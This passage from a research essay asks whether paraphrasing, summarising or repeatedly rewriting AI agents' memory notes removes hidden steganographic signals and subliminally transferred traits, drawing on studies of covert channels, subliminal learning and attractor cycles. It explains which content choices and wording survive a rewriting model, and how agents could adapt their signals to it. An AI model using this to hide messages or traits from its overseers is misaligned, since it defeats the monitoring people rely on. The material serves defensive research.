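At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 20-kilobyte memory file could still hold about 60 hidden bits after paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt measured 0.6 bits per character in ordinary answers, so 60 bits is the information in about 100 characters of text, or one fairly short sentence. That is too little for hidden reasoning, which was their main concern, or for the 250-bit instruction to weaken a safety test, which would need about 83 kilobytes of notes. But it is enough to choose among four existing behaviors thirty times.

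A low density of hidden bits is therefore better protection for reasoning than for memory. A model that reasons in a hidden code has to pass on its intermediate results repeatedly, and paraphrasing the text at several points limits how much can go from one part to the next. A memory store keeps everything, so its hidden capacity grows with every note, although a reader can use only the part of the store that is in its prompt at the time. Claude Code loads at most 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a conversation, which would hold 75 hidden bits at the same rate, and any topic files it opens would add to that.

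The other measurements give very different totals. At Shportko's 14 bits per kilobyte, the 20-kilobyte file could hold 280 bits, enough for the spelled-out instruction. With the watermarks that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, almost no information would survive. If a writer used the whole file for about 500 independent repetitions of a single bit, and the decoder read each one correctly 50.9 percent of the time, a majority vote would be right only about two times in three. So for memory, it matters less whether the average is 2 or 3 bits per kilobyte than whether the rewriting model composes new sentences and whether the signal is in the wording.

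These totals are upper limits for a writer that intends to hide something and a reader that knows how to decode it. The decoders in the watermark tests were programs with a secret key. An ordinary agent reading its notes doesn't run such a program and may not know any code. An unintended bias in phrasing would probably use the available capacity much less efficiently. But it could still shift the reader's choices without being decoded as a message, and none of these experiments measured such shifts.

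They also leave out the writer's ability to adapt to the rewriting. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would choose or train the rewriting model after the writer was finished, so they excluded methods that exploit a particular rewriting model's weaknesses. But an agent often sees its old notes in rewritten form, which gives it a chance to adapt. Dineen and colleagues found that rewriting cut the accuracy of an established four-way signal between GPT-5.6 Sol agents from 98.8 to 45 percent, but three pairs whose messages were rewritten from the first exchange still reached 75 to 87.5 percent. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, rewriting cut the established signal from about 1.9 bits per message to 0.14, while the pairs that had adapted transmitted 0.8 to 1.3 bits. Agents that share a memory store would rarely get as much practice with one another, but if they did, a test that adds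 rewriting only at the end would miss what they could learn.

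## What survives a good paraphrase?

A good paraphrase keeps a note's meaning, so it also keeps any information the writer conveyed through their choice of content, such as which example the note gives, which advice comes first and which number it recommends. A better rewriting model wouldn't remove this information, because a paraphrase that changed the content would no longer be faithful.

Call the note's content C. After an ideal rewrite, the note T′ reveals no more about a hidden message M than C does. But a faithful T′ also lets the reader recover C, so it can't reveal less. Therefore

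I(M; T′) = I(M; C)

A good paraphrase removes all of the hidden message if the message is unrelated to the content, but none of it if the content alone determines the message.

Suppose the agent that wrote the note about the nightly export had several equally good options. It could have split the job by region, month, customer or product. Any pause from 20 to 51 seconds between the parts would have prevented the failure, and the next agent could run three checks afterwards in any order. The choice of split can carry 2 bits, the length of the pause in whole seconds 5 bits, and the order of the checks log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The total is about 9.6 bits, nearly as much as the ten word choices in the original note carried. A model that rewrites the note but keeps the advice exactly as given preserves all 9.6 bits.

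The content of an agent's notes can also reflect a trait without any hidden encoding. An agent that tends to skip failing tests might record every shortcut that saved time and leave out the bugs that a test caught. Each sentence could be true, but a rewriting model that sees only the notes can't restore what the agent left out.

### Choices that a rewriting model has to keep

A rewriting model could in principle replace one arbitrary choice with another, but Roger and Greenblatt point out that it may understand a text perfectly and still be unable to produce a good alternative. For example, it might recognize that a large prime number in a cryptographic program could hide information, but be unable to generate another. In other cases, it may not understand the text well enough to identify what it can safely change.

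Producing an alternative is especially hard with memory, because the alternative usually has to be true. Suppose a note says that order 48213 triggers a bug. Any other order that triggers the bug would be just as useful, but the rewriting model can't identify one without the agent's tests. Roger and Greenblatt attribute the problem to the rewriting model being weaker than the writer, but a stronger model would have the same difficulty here. A file name chosen by the agent may also be arbitrary, but the rewriting model can't change it in the note without renaming the file and updating every program that opens it.

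A rewriting model's lack of understanding matters most for code and constants. If an agent leaves a note for the next agent to set a time limit of 47 seconds, the 47 could have been carefully measured or chosen arbitrarily. A rewriting model that can't tell which has to keep the number, along with anything hidden in it, or risk breaking something by changing it. Roger and Greenblatt did not test code, but they thought it might be harder to paraphrase.

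As a partial remedy, they suggest penalizing the writer for unusual choices where a standard one exists. An evaluator could mark down a text that doesn't use the best-known example of a concept, such as the first one in its Wikipedia article, or that uses a prime number from outside the common cryptographic libraries. For agent memory, a developer could require round numbers for time limits and a fixed convention for file names. These rules leave the writer fewer choices before the note reaches the rewriting model. They do little about facts specific to one project, which are often the main reason to keep notes.

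### A sentiment that survived rewriting

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing weakened a hidden influence in training data but fell far short of eliminating it. The data consisted of short, harmless-looking answers to everyday requests. Training on them made a student model favor a particular target, either Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. To test paraphrasing as a defense, the researchers had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer before training the students. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question, such as which president was its favorite, and counted how often it named the target.

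The table gives these rates as percentages, first without paraphrasing and then with it. The first figure in each pair comes from a comparison run in which the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 → 44 | 66 → 32 | 58 → 46 | 64 → 40 |
| Reagan | 80 → 60 | 78 → 24 | 98 → 70 | 72 → 46 |
| Stalin | 33 → 8 | 59 → 22 | 18 → 8 | 35 → 27 |
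| United Kingdom | 50 → 44 | 36 → 52 | 48 → 30 | 32 → 22 |

On average, the rate fell from 55.7 to 35.9 percent. Students trained on clean data named the targets only 0.25 percent of the time.

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions in the two GPT models "marginal". That is a reasonable description of the protection, since a student that names the target in a third of its answers has clearly picked up the sentiment, but it understates how much the rate fell. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan less than a third as often after paraphrasing, and the average over all 16 combinations fell by 36 percent. Paraphrasing also did better on average than the other five treatments in the main comparison. In one of those, an AI judge that was told the target and given a full description of the method flagged at most 6 percent of the answers, and students trained on the rest still named the target 47.7 percent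 of the time.

The individual figures are noisy. Paraphrasing seemed to strengthen GPT-4.1 Mini's sentiment toward the United Kingdom, but that may be chance. OLMo-2 named Stalin in 2 percent of its answers after training on the complete data and in 35 percent after training on a random nine tenths of it. Deleting data at random shouldn't have raised the figure, so training runs probably vary a good deal by chance. With the complete data as the baseline, the average was 50.7 percent, and paraphrasing lowered it by 29 percent instead of 36.

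The answers also gave the rewriting model little wording to change. "Charlotte Bronte" became "By Charlotte Bronte". In a list of things people forget when planning a party, "bin liners" became "trash bags", which removed a British expression, but the list kept the same three items in the same order. A memory note of several sentences would contain more wording for a rewriting model to replace, and also more choices of content that a faithful paraphrase would keep.

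It is not clear whether the wording or the content carried the sentiment. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in early training, linking subtle patterns of wording and framing to a target. This would explain why the influence reached students unrelated to the model that wrote the answers. It also fits their finding that requests with many possible answers transferred the sentiment better than requests with few, which give the writer less freedom. But they do not establish which features of the text are responsible. Separating wording from content is difficult even in experiments designed to do it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, could not fully rule out subtle differences in meaning between their paraphrases.

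These results concern training on roughly 50,000 samples, all from a writer with the sentiment. They don't show that an agent would adopt the sentiment after reading a few such answers in its prompt, and are more relevant to a developer who trains a model on stored notes. The influence weakened when Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, so notes from many unaffected agents could dilute the influence of one affected agent.

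### A trace spread across the whole dataset

If no single answer gives the sentiment away, it may still be visible in all of them together. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, searched for it with embeddings, which here are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text. They compared each answer with clean answers to the same request, and averaged the differences over the dataset D:

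signature(D) = average of [e(answer) − e(clean answers)]

Here, e is the embedding. Subtracting the clean answers removes most of what comes from the request itself, and averaging cancels much of the variation between answers. The remaining signature is whatever the writer adds consistently. Jürß and Liò then checked which of 780 candidate terms had embeddings closest to this signature.

When the teacher was known and an unbiased version of it supplied the clean answers, the 20 closest terms included one related to the true bias in 97 percent of cases and one related to some other bias in 7 percent of comparisons. When the teacher was unknown and other models supplied the clean answers, these figures were 57 and 11 percent. The method's Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.83 with a known teacher and 0.46 with an unknown one.

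This fits the explanation that subliminal learning comes from many weak correlations adding up over thousands of examples. It also helps explain why the AI judge did so badly even with a full description of what to look for. The judge rated answers one at a time, but the signature appears only in the average across many answers.

Teachers with the same bias left different traces. For the United Kingdom, the words closest to GPT-4.1's signature included "telly" and "bloke", while those closest to Gemma's included "Antiques" and "Vintage", and those closest to Qwen's included "Enjoy" and "Celebrate". These words need not occur in the answers, but they suggest what kind of difference the method detected. A rewriting model could easily replace "telly" with "television". But a faithful paraphrase would preserve a model's tendency to bring up old furniture more often than other models do, because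 that is a choice of content.

The method identifies a topic but not the attitude toward it, so text arguing against Catholicism might have much the same signature as text arguing for it. Jürß and Liò also don't show that students learn from the differences that the signature captures. To use the method on agent memory, a developer would need notes on the same tasks from an agent known to be unaffected. Getting these is possible in a test but harder when the notes being checked come from ordinary use.

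### Recognizing the author of a paraphrase

Paraphrased text also contains clues to which model wrote the original. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained a classifier to identify the model behind each answer, using 10,000 answers per model, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each rewritten set. These classifiers still identified the original model 91.4 percent of the time after paraphrasing, 91.8 percent after translation into Chinese, and 58.1 percent after reduction to a one-paragraph summary.

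Sun and colleagues conclude that a text's meaning does more to identify the model that wrote it than the exact words do. The translation result supports this, because almost none of the original English words remain. When they had a language model describe how the models' writing differed, it reported that GPT-4o tended to add background and explain at length, while Claude kept to the essential points. A paraphrase or translation keeps the added explanations, but a summary drops many of them, which may be why accuracy fell so much further with summaries.

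An ordinary paraphrase leaves many of the original words in place. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) studied eight mostly newer models, with only about 800 answers from each. Their main classifier identified which model wrote an answer 81.4 percent of the time on the original text and 71.9 percent after a full paraphrase, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. When they also stripped the paraphrases of formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and opening and closing words, accuracy fell to 55.9 percent. On the full paraphrases, a classifier that used only words and parts of words scored 68.2 percent, while one that used embeddings scored 57.8 percent. Some of the surviving evidence is therefore probably wording that the rewriting model didn't change.

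This doesn't mean that a paraphrase passes on the author's traits. A fingerprint that is the same in every note can't carry a message, because the writer would have to vary something from note to note to send even one bit. If one model writes all the notes in a memory store, the author's identity has zero entropy.

The classifiers were trained only to identify the author, using hundreds or thousands of labeled answers per author. An agent reading a note has no such labels and has a different task. Even if it could recognize the author, it would have no particular reason to adopt the author's preferences.

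A fingerprint is also a poor predictor of what a student trained on the text will learn. A classifier can recognize text from a model unrelated to it, but subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*.

A trait would have to show up as a difference between two versions of the same writer, one with the trait and one without it. These versions share most of their fingerprint, so their text is harder to tell apart than that of GPT-4o and Claude. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written an answer 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Modarres and colleagues distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They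 also detected differences between a base model and versions of it fine-tuned with LoRA on mathematics problems, so even a small amount of extra training can leave a trace.

Style passes from model to model through training. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could then tell the two copies' answers apart 98.9 percent of the time. In another test, training Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations reduced a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. These results show ordinary imitation of unparaphrased text. Training rewards a student model for writing like its data, so the student would pick up the style whether or not it also acquired a preference or a disposition to misbehave.

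### Signals that adapt to rewriting

If agents learn while a model is rewriting their messages, learning favors signals that survive the rewriting, because only those can help the agents. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, found that paraphrasing did not fully stop covert communication that models had learned through rewards. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, agents also learned to signal through rewritten messages.

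This kind of learning requires feedback, because an agent that never finds out what happened to its notes can't discover which signals survive rewriting. The risk is greater if a developer uses reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks that span several sessions, with the rewriting model in place. The reward then depends partly on what the later agent does with the rewritten notes, so a hidden signal could increase the reward even if no one asked for it.

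Replacing the rewriting model after training would help against some of these signals. If the agents have learned to hide a signal in parentheses because one rewriting model never changes the text there, a model that rewrites differently would probably break it. A signal based on which facts the writer mentions would survive, because any faithful rewriting model keeps the facts.

According to *Conceptual Steganography*, a rewriting model told which feature to standardize removes much more hidden information than an ordinary paraphrase does, though not all of it. Developers of ordinary agents usually don't suspect a particular code, but they can still have the rewriting model standardize choices that clearly don't matter, for instance by sorting independent items alphabetically or rounding numbers that don't need to be exact. For each such rule, someone has to decide which details a later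 agent can do without, and a mistake could remove the detail that made the note worth saving.

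## Can the model that does the rewriting pass on traits of its own?

However strict its rules, a rewriting model still has to choose words for each note, and its own traits can make some choices more likely. The rewritten notes may therefore carry a trait that the originals didn't, even if the rewrite removes all the information in the original writer's choice of words.

A shared rewriting model can also make such a trace more uniform. Suppose a company pools 10,000 notes from ten agents, one of which has an unwanted trait. About 1,000 notes may carry traces of it. If the company then rewrites all the notes with a model that has a trait of its own, all 10,000 may carry traces of the model's trait. In the training experiments by Schrodi and colleagues, mixing data from several teachers mostly prevented transfer. Rewriting everything with a single model undoes that mixing, at least in the wording.

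### Paraphrases by a model that loves dolphins

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether a preference can pass through paraphrases that keep the original meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal. The model then wrote 15 or 16 paraphrases of each of 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. They instructed it to paraphrase faithfully and told it that its own views were irrelevant.

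GPT-4o mini scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also discarded paraphrases with words that might hint at the animal. For dolphins these included "ocean" and "swim", and for eagles even "sharp" and "powerful". They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples, then asked it to name its favorite animal, using 50 different wordings 200 times each. They trained a control student on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the system prompt.

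The table shows how often each model named the animal, in percent. The last column gives the difference between the two students in percentage points, with its 95 percent confidence interval.

| Animal | Before training | Neutral paraphrases | Animal lover's paraphrases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
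| Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

The effect is clear for dolphins and eagles but small or uncertain for the rest. The owl result is not statistically significant, and the wolf result (p = 0.026) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five animals. Earlier runs with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, showed no effect.

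The effect persisted even when the original sentences were hostile to the animal. When a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased hostile statements, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies, the student trained on its paraphrases still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control did. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same sentences produced no significant increase, so frequent mentions of the animal don't explain the result. Developers can't assume, then, that training a model on notes critical of something will reduce its preference for that thing.

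Some of the signal might still have been in the meaning. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected 1 to 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases it checked. The researchers found nine rejected hostile paraphrases that softened or reversed the original meaning. In one, "Many ecosystems would benefit more from reallocating dolphin budgets" became a sentence about redirecting funds towards dolphins. Such cases seem too rare to account for the effect. Slight differences in tone are harder to rule out. The word "harmony" appeared ten times in the eagle lover's paraphrases and never in the neutral ones, but some differences like this will arise by chance when so many words are compared. Gisler and colleagues did not have people check whether the paraphrases as a whole kept the original meaning.

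The experiment used one small model as both teacher and student, and tested only animal preferences. The student trained on its 10,000 examples ten times, so the result doesn't show that an agent would change after reading rewritten notes in its prompt. The teacher's system prompt also included an instruction to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, which no developer would give a rewriting model. A real rewriting model would more likely have acquired a trait in training, which can weaken transfer. In tests with number lists, Blank and colleagues found that students named cats 19.2 percent of the time when the teacher's preference came from fine-tuning, compared with 67.7 percent when it came from a system prompt.

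### Other models and a more serious trait

Blank and colleagues reproduced the paraphrase result with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1 nano. A teacher model with a preference for tigers paraphrased answers to everyday requests, and its student came to prefer tigers too, despite a stricter filter. As with number lists, a single steering vector accounted for most of the transfer.

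Misalignment can pass through paraphrased data too, but it's less clear that the wording carries it. In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, researchers used a version that had become misaligned through fine-tuning, so nothing in its prompt told it to express the trait. They had it paraphrase everyday answers and trained an ordinary copy of the model on 10,000 of the paraphrases. The copy then gave misaligned replies 5.5 percent of the time, up from 0.3 percent.

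However, the teacher often changed the content despite being instructed to preserve it. For example, it turned three tips for staying healthy into advice to eat high-calorie food and sleep less. A judge removed answers that scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment, but it checked for harm, not for changes in meaning. The remaining answers averaged only about 80. Part of the misalignment may have been in what the answers said, and comparing them with the originals could have revealed it.

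### Summaries of the news

Memory software often summarizes instead of paraphrasing. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) tested summaries while developing a method for finding unknown traits. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved one of nine animals, then asked it to summarize news articles in three or four bullet points. They left out articles that mentioned the animal and rejected summaries that named it. GPT-4.1 then checked the rest for even subtle references. For whales, 14,715 of 15,000 summaries passed.

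Student models that started from the same Qwen model were trained on 10,000 examples for each animal, in five runs. After training on the whale-loving model's summaries, they named the whale close to 100 percent of the time. The giraffe-loving model's summaries had no effect, and the results for other animals were mixed. Egan and colleagues do not explain why the results differed, so a developer who tests a summarizing model with one harmless trait can't infer how strongly it would pass on another.

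The whale result is larger than anything Gisler and colleagues found with paraphrases, but the two are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and a summary gives its writer more freedom than a paraphrase. A model reducing a long article to a few bullet points has to choose which facts to keep, and the filters checked for references to the animal, not for whether the selection was balanced. The preference could have been carried by the choice of facts, the wording or both. The distinction hardly matters to someone who plans to train on summarized memory, since both end up in the notes.

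The preference appeared in answers to ordinary questions that looked nothing like requests for a summary. By contrast, students trained on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning showed little preference until they were asked to reason in the same format.

The effect could be weaker with agent memory, because the students saw each summary with its source article, whereas a memory store usually keeps only the summary of a session.

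### When an agent summarizes its own memory

The writer, the rewriting model and the reader are often the same model. Rewriting then does little to remove traces of a trait stored in the model's parameters, because the new wording comes from those same parameters. But the reader has those parameters too, so it already has the trait.

In theory, even training on such notes need not strengthen it. If P(x) is the model's probability of writing a text x, and ∇ log P(x) is the change in its parameters that makes x more likely, then

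Σ P(x) ∇ log P(x) = Σ ∇P(x) = ∇1 = 0

The changes cancel on average because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. They cancel only if the model trains on its own unfiltered text, with the same prompt it had when it wrote that text. Real notes rarely meet those conditions. The paraphrases in the control runs by Gisler and colleagues did not meet them either, because the researchers sampled at a high randomness setting and then filtered the results. Neutral paraphrases of unrelated sentences raised the rate for eagles from 13.6 to 18.9 percent, although the teacher had not been told to love eagles. Neutral paraphrases of the hostile eagle sentences did not raise it, so the increase may be an accident of the dataset.

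The risk is greater when the model that writes the summary differs temporarily from the one that will read it. Most of the teachers in these experiments got their trait from a system prompt. An agent that summarizes its own session likewise has the whole session in its prompt, including web pages and messages from other agents. If any of that has changed its behavior, it may also have changed its phrasing, as the instruction to love dolphins did. The experiments don't test this case. A simple precaution would be to have a fresh copy of the model rewrite the summary without seeing anything else, though the summary's contents could still affect that copy.

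Notes can also outlast the model that wrote them. Suppose a developer finds a trait in an agent, retrains the agent to remove it, and later fine-tunes the new version on notes that the old version summarized. Both versions come from the same base model, so the notes could restore part of the trait. Blank and colleagues found indirect support for this when they compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions directly and the other to reason first. Each version's trait vectors helped it predict the other's number lists, although less than they helped it predict its own. The test did not measure whether either version acquired a preference.

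### Choosing the rewriting model

If a developer may train the reader on the notes, having a copy of the reader rewrite them is risky whenever the copy could have a trait that the reader lacks. Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 2.0 percent of its answers before training and 67.7 percent after training on number lists from a copy of itself with a preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same lists, the rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. So models in the same product family can pass on almost nothing to each other through numbers if they come from separate training runs.

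Models with different product names can also be related closely enough to pass traits to each other. Anthropic reports that number lists from GPT-4.1 passed traits to GPT-4o and vice versa, probably because both came from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. A customer who uses two models from one company may not be able to find out whether they share a checkpoint.

A rewriter from a different model family than the student is less likely to pass on traits that depend on wording. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on number lists from OLMo teachers and the reverse, with three animals each. The largest increase in how often a student named the animal was from 11.9 to 13.2 percent, and in several cases the rate fell. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo. The student beat every control in 14 percent of runs, more often than chance would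 explain, but its median gain in those runs was only 2.5 points. The misalignment in the paraphrased answers also barely transferred between Llama and Qwen. It increased in a Llama student trained on Qwen's paraphrases but not in a Qwen student trained on Llama's.

This protection is weaker if the rewriting model can influence what the notes say. The free-form answers that Draganov and colleagues used carried sentiments from one model family to another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites follow-up work that attributes this to subtle traces of meaning, which people and AI judges can often identify by reading the data. If that is right, reviewers have a better chance of noticing what a rewriting model from another family passes on than what a related model does, because more of it has to be in the content. Close paraphrases would also be safer than summaries when the rewriting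 model comes from another family, because a summary gives the model more control over the content.

Using a rewriting model from a different family than the reader makes transfer less likely but widens the range of traits that could transfer. A model from another company may have preferences that the reader's developer has never tested for, whereas an exact copy of the reader can't introduce a stable trait that the reader lacks.

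A weaker model that the developer trusts is less able to preserve a hidden message on purpose, which is the advantage Roger and Greenblatt wanted, but it can still pass on traits. In one set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. The students in these experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text, so the result applies only indirectly to stored notes, but a small model still needs testing as much as a large one does.

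A rewriting model that shows no subliminal learning when tested on its own outputs might still pass traits to a different model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found no sign of subliminal learning in Ministral, a family of small models from the French company Mistral, and suggests finding out what makes Ministral different. This result could mean that Ministral doesn't pass on traits, doesn't acquire them, or both. Tang and colleagues found that these two abilities develop separately. Number lists from one early version of Pythia-160M changed later versions more than they changed that version itself.

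Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For agent memory, this means recording the rewriting model and its version with each note. If a test later exposes a trait, the developer can then find the affected notes and rewrite them from the originals, which must be kept where the agent can't read them.

All of this evidence about model families comes from experiments that trained models. Switching families may help less when an agent only reads the notes in its prompt, because the phrasings that Boix-Adsera and Tessler found often worked across models.

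## Do repeated summaries and fixed record formats clean memory better?

A summary can remove details that a faithful paraphrase has to keep. In one version of the note about the nightly export, the writer had about 9.6 bits of free choice: how to split the job (2 bits), how many seconds to pause between the parts (5 bits) and the order of three checks (2.6 bits). A faithful paraphrase keeps all three choices, while a summary such as "Split the export by region and check it afterwards" keeps only the first, which carries 2 bits.

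Models tend to keep the details that the next step of the task seems to need. If they dropped details at random instead, a summary that kept 40 percent of them would pass on about 40 percent of the hidden bits. Under the summary guidelines in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a model should copy any value that a later command will use, and drop the explanation of a conclusion once the conclusion is on record. A summary that follows these guidelines would keep a value such as a 37-second pause, along with its 5 hidden bits, and drop the reasoning that could have shown a reviewer whether 37 was a sensible choice.

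Repeated summarizing may not remove information hidden in such details. The prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026) has a model retell the story of its past work in less detail each time, but carry forward items of knowledge without shortening them. Anything hidden in those items would stay there.

*StegoMemory* (Mukhopadhyay and Nair, 2026) measured this directly in agent memory. It found hidden content in 41.2 percent of trials. The content was still intact after the memory-write step in 29.8 percent of trials and recoverable in a later session in 25.4 percent. The memory-write step therefore destroyed a little over a quarter of the hidden content, although it was not included as a defense.

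### Rewriting the same note many times

Memory software may rewrite a note every time it tidies its memory. If each rewrite removes part of the hidden information, enough rewrites might remove nearly all of it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to work out when this happens by treating repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here the state is the current text, and the model sees no earlier version.

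Suppose two hidden messages lead to two different probability distributions over notes, X and Y. Let P stand for one rewrite by a certain model with a certain prompt. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

where D is relative entropy. As with the data-processing inequality, a rewrite can't make the two messages easier to tell apart, but the two sides can be equal, in which case rewriting achieves nothing.

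The ten word choices in the export note show both possibilities. One rewrite by a model that keeps the writer's word half the time and otherwise picks at random leaves about 1.9 of their ten bits. After n rewrites, the chance that a word still matches the original is

pₙ = 1/2 + (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

That is 62.5 percent after two rewrites, which leaves 0.46 bits, and about 56 percent after three, which leaves 0.11 bits. Each further rewrite removes about three quarters of what is left.

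If a model always replaces a word with the other one in its pair, "often" becomes "frequently", and the next rewrite turns it back. All ten bits survive any number of rewrites, as long as the reader knows whether that number is odd or even. A reader who doesn't know loses only one bit, because all ten words change together, which preserves the pattern among them.

In general, a chain loses all trace of its starting point if it meets two conditions. It must have a single recurrent class, which is a set of texts that it can't leave once it has entered, and it must not move around that set in a fixed cycle. Geng and colleagues point out that neither condition is guaranteed for language models.

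A single recurrent class would make a memory store useless, since every note would eventually turn into the same text or move among the same set of texts, whatever it originally said. A developer wants a separate class for each content, with thorough mixing among the phrasings within it. With real models, different phrasings of a note may never mix, which preserves hidden information, and the content may drift, which damages the memory.

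### Paraphrases that go in circles

Language models do show the fixed rhythm that prevents mixing when they paraphrase repeatedly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar groups of phrasings, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. In one chain, the filibuster was a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

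They measured the cycle with the score

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama-3-70B, which had a weaker cycle, scored 0.60. For comparison, two texts that differ as much as a text and its direct paraphrase would score about 0.32.

The cycle persisted when Wang, Li and colleagues switched among four prompts or four models, and when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. Moving words around lowered it to 0.62.

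A cycle preserves hidden information only if different phrasings of the same note lead to different cycles, or to different positions in the same one. Otherwise, the writer's choice of phrasing has no lasting effect. The score τ doesn't distinguish these cases, because it compares a chain only with itself. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that different models tend toward the same common phrasings, which would help sanitization.

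An example from Geng and colleagues shows how repeated paraphrasing could preserve a hidden signal. Under greedy decoding, where a model always takes its most likely next token, Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Because each rewrite in this setting depends only on the sentence before it, a writer's choice between "begin" and "start" would be recoverable after any number of rewrites. Llama-3.1-8B moved from the same sentence to two others, about a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins", and did not return to the original.

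Randomness makes such exact cycles less common. With sampling instead of greedy decoding, the chains produced many more distinct sentences over 50 rounds. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, though individual sentences often did. Both results are relevant to memory notes, which usually have several sentences. A developer who relies on repeated paraphrasing should use some randomness and vary the prompt, but neither guarantees that the phrasings mix.

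### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on a version of the children's game, in which each player whispers a message to the next and the last player often hears something quite different. Each chain had 50 steps and used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The study measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step.

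They looked for attractors, values toward which a property moves wherever it starts. To find them, they fitted a straight line to the results:

value after 50 steps = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value toward I/(1 − s), the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. Suppose two notes differ by 0.8 in how favorably they describe a tool, and s is 0.2. After 50 rewrites they differ by 0.16, and after 100 by about 0.03. If s were 1, the difference would stay at 0.8.

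Attraction was weakest when the models were told to rephrase. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, but the spread of positivity scores stayed close to its starting level. An optimistic or gloomy slant in an agent's notes could therefore last through many careful rewrites, even after most of the original words are gone. The attractors also differed between models. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average and GPT-4o mini made them longer, so repeated rewriting can replace the writer's habits with those of the rewriting model, perhaps including its traits.

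*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small changes in phrasing, meaning and factual detail accumulate when models repeatedly translate or rephrase a text. Lower temperature and stricter prompts reduced these changes. But in tests of one model by Perez and colleagues, higher temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing, so the final text depended less on the original. Settings that preserve a note's facts may therefore also preserve any hidden encoding in it.

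### Old notes and new ones

Repeated rewriting can keep hidden information from accumulating in a memory store. Suppose an agent adds one export note per session and, after each session, the software rewrites every note in the store with the model that keeps a word half the time. The newest note holds 1.9 hidden bits in its wording, the one before it 0.46, the one before that 0.11, and so on. The total stays below about 2.5 bits however many notes the store contains. If the software rewrote each note only once, a hundred notes would hold about 189 bits.

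But the 2.5 bits are still enough to select one of four behaviors, and most of them are in the newest note, which has been rewritten only once. Repeated rewriting helps more against a long message spread over many notes, because the early parts degrade before the later ones arrive.

### What useful memory loses

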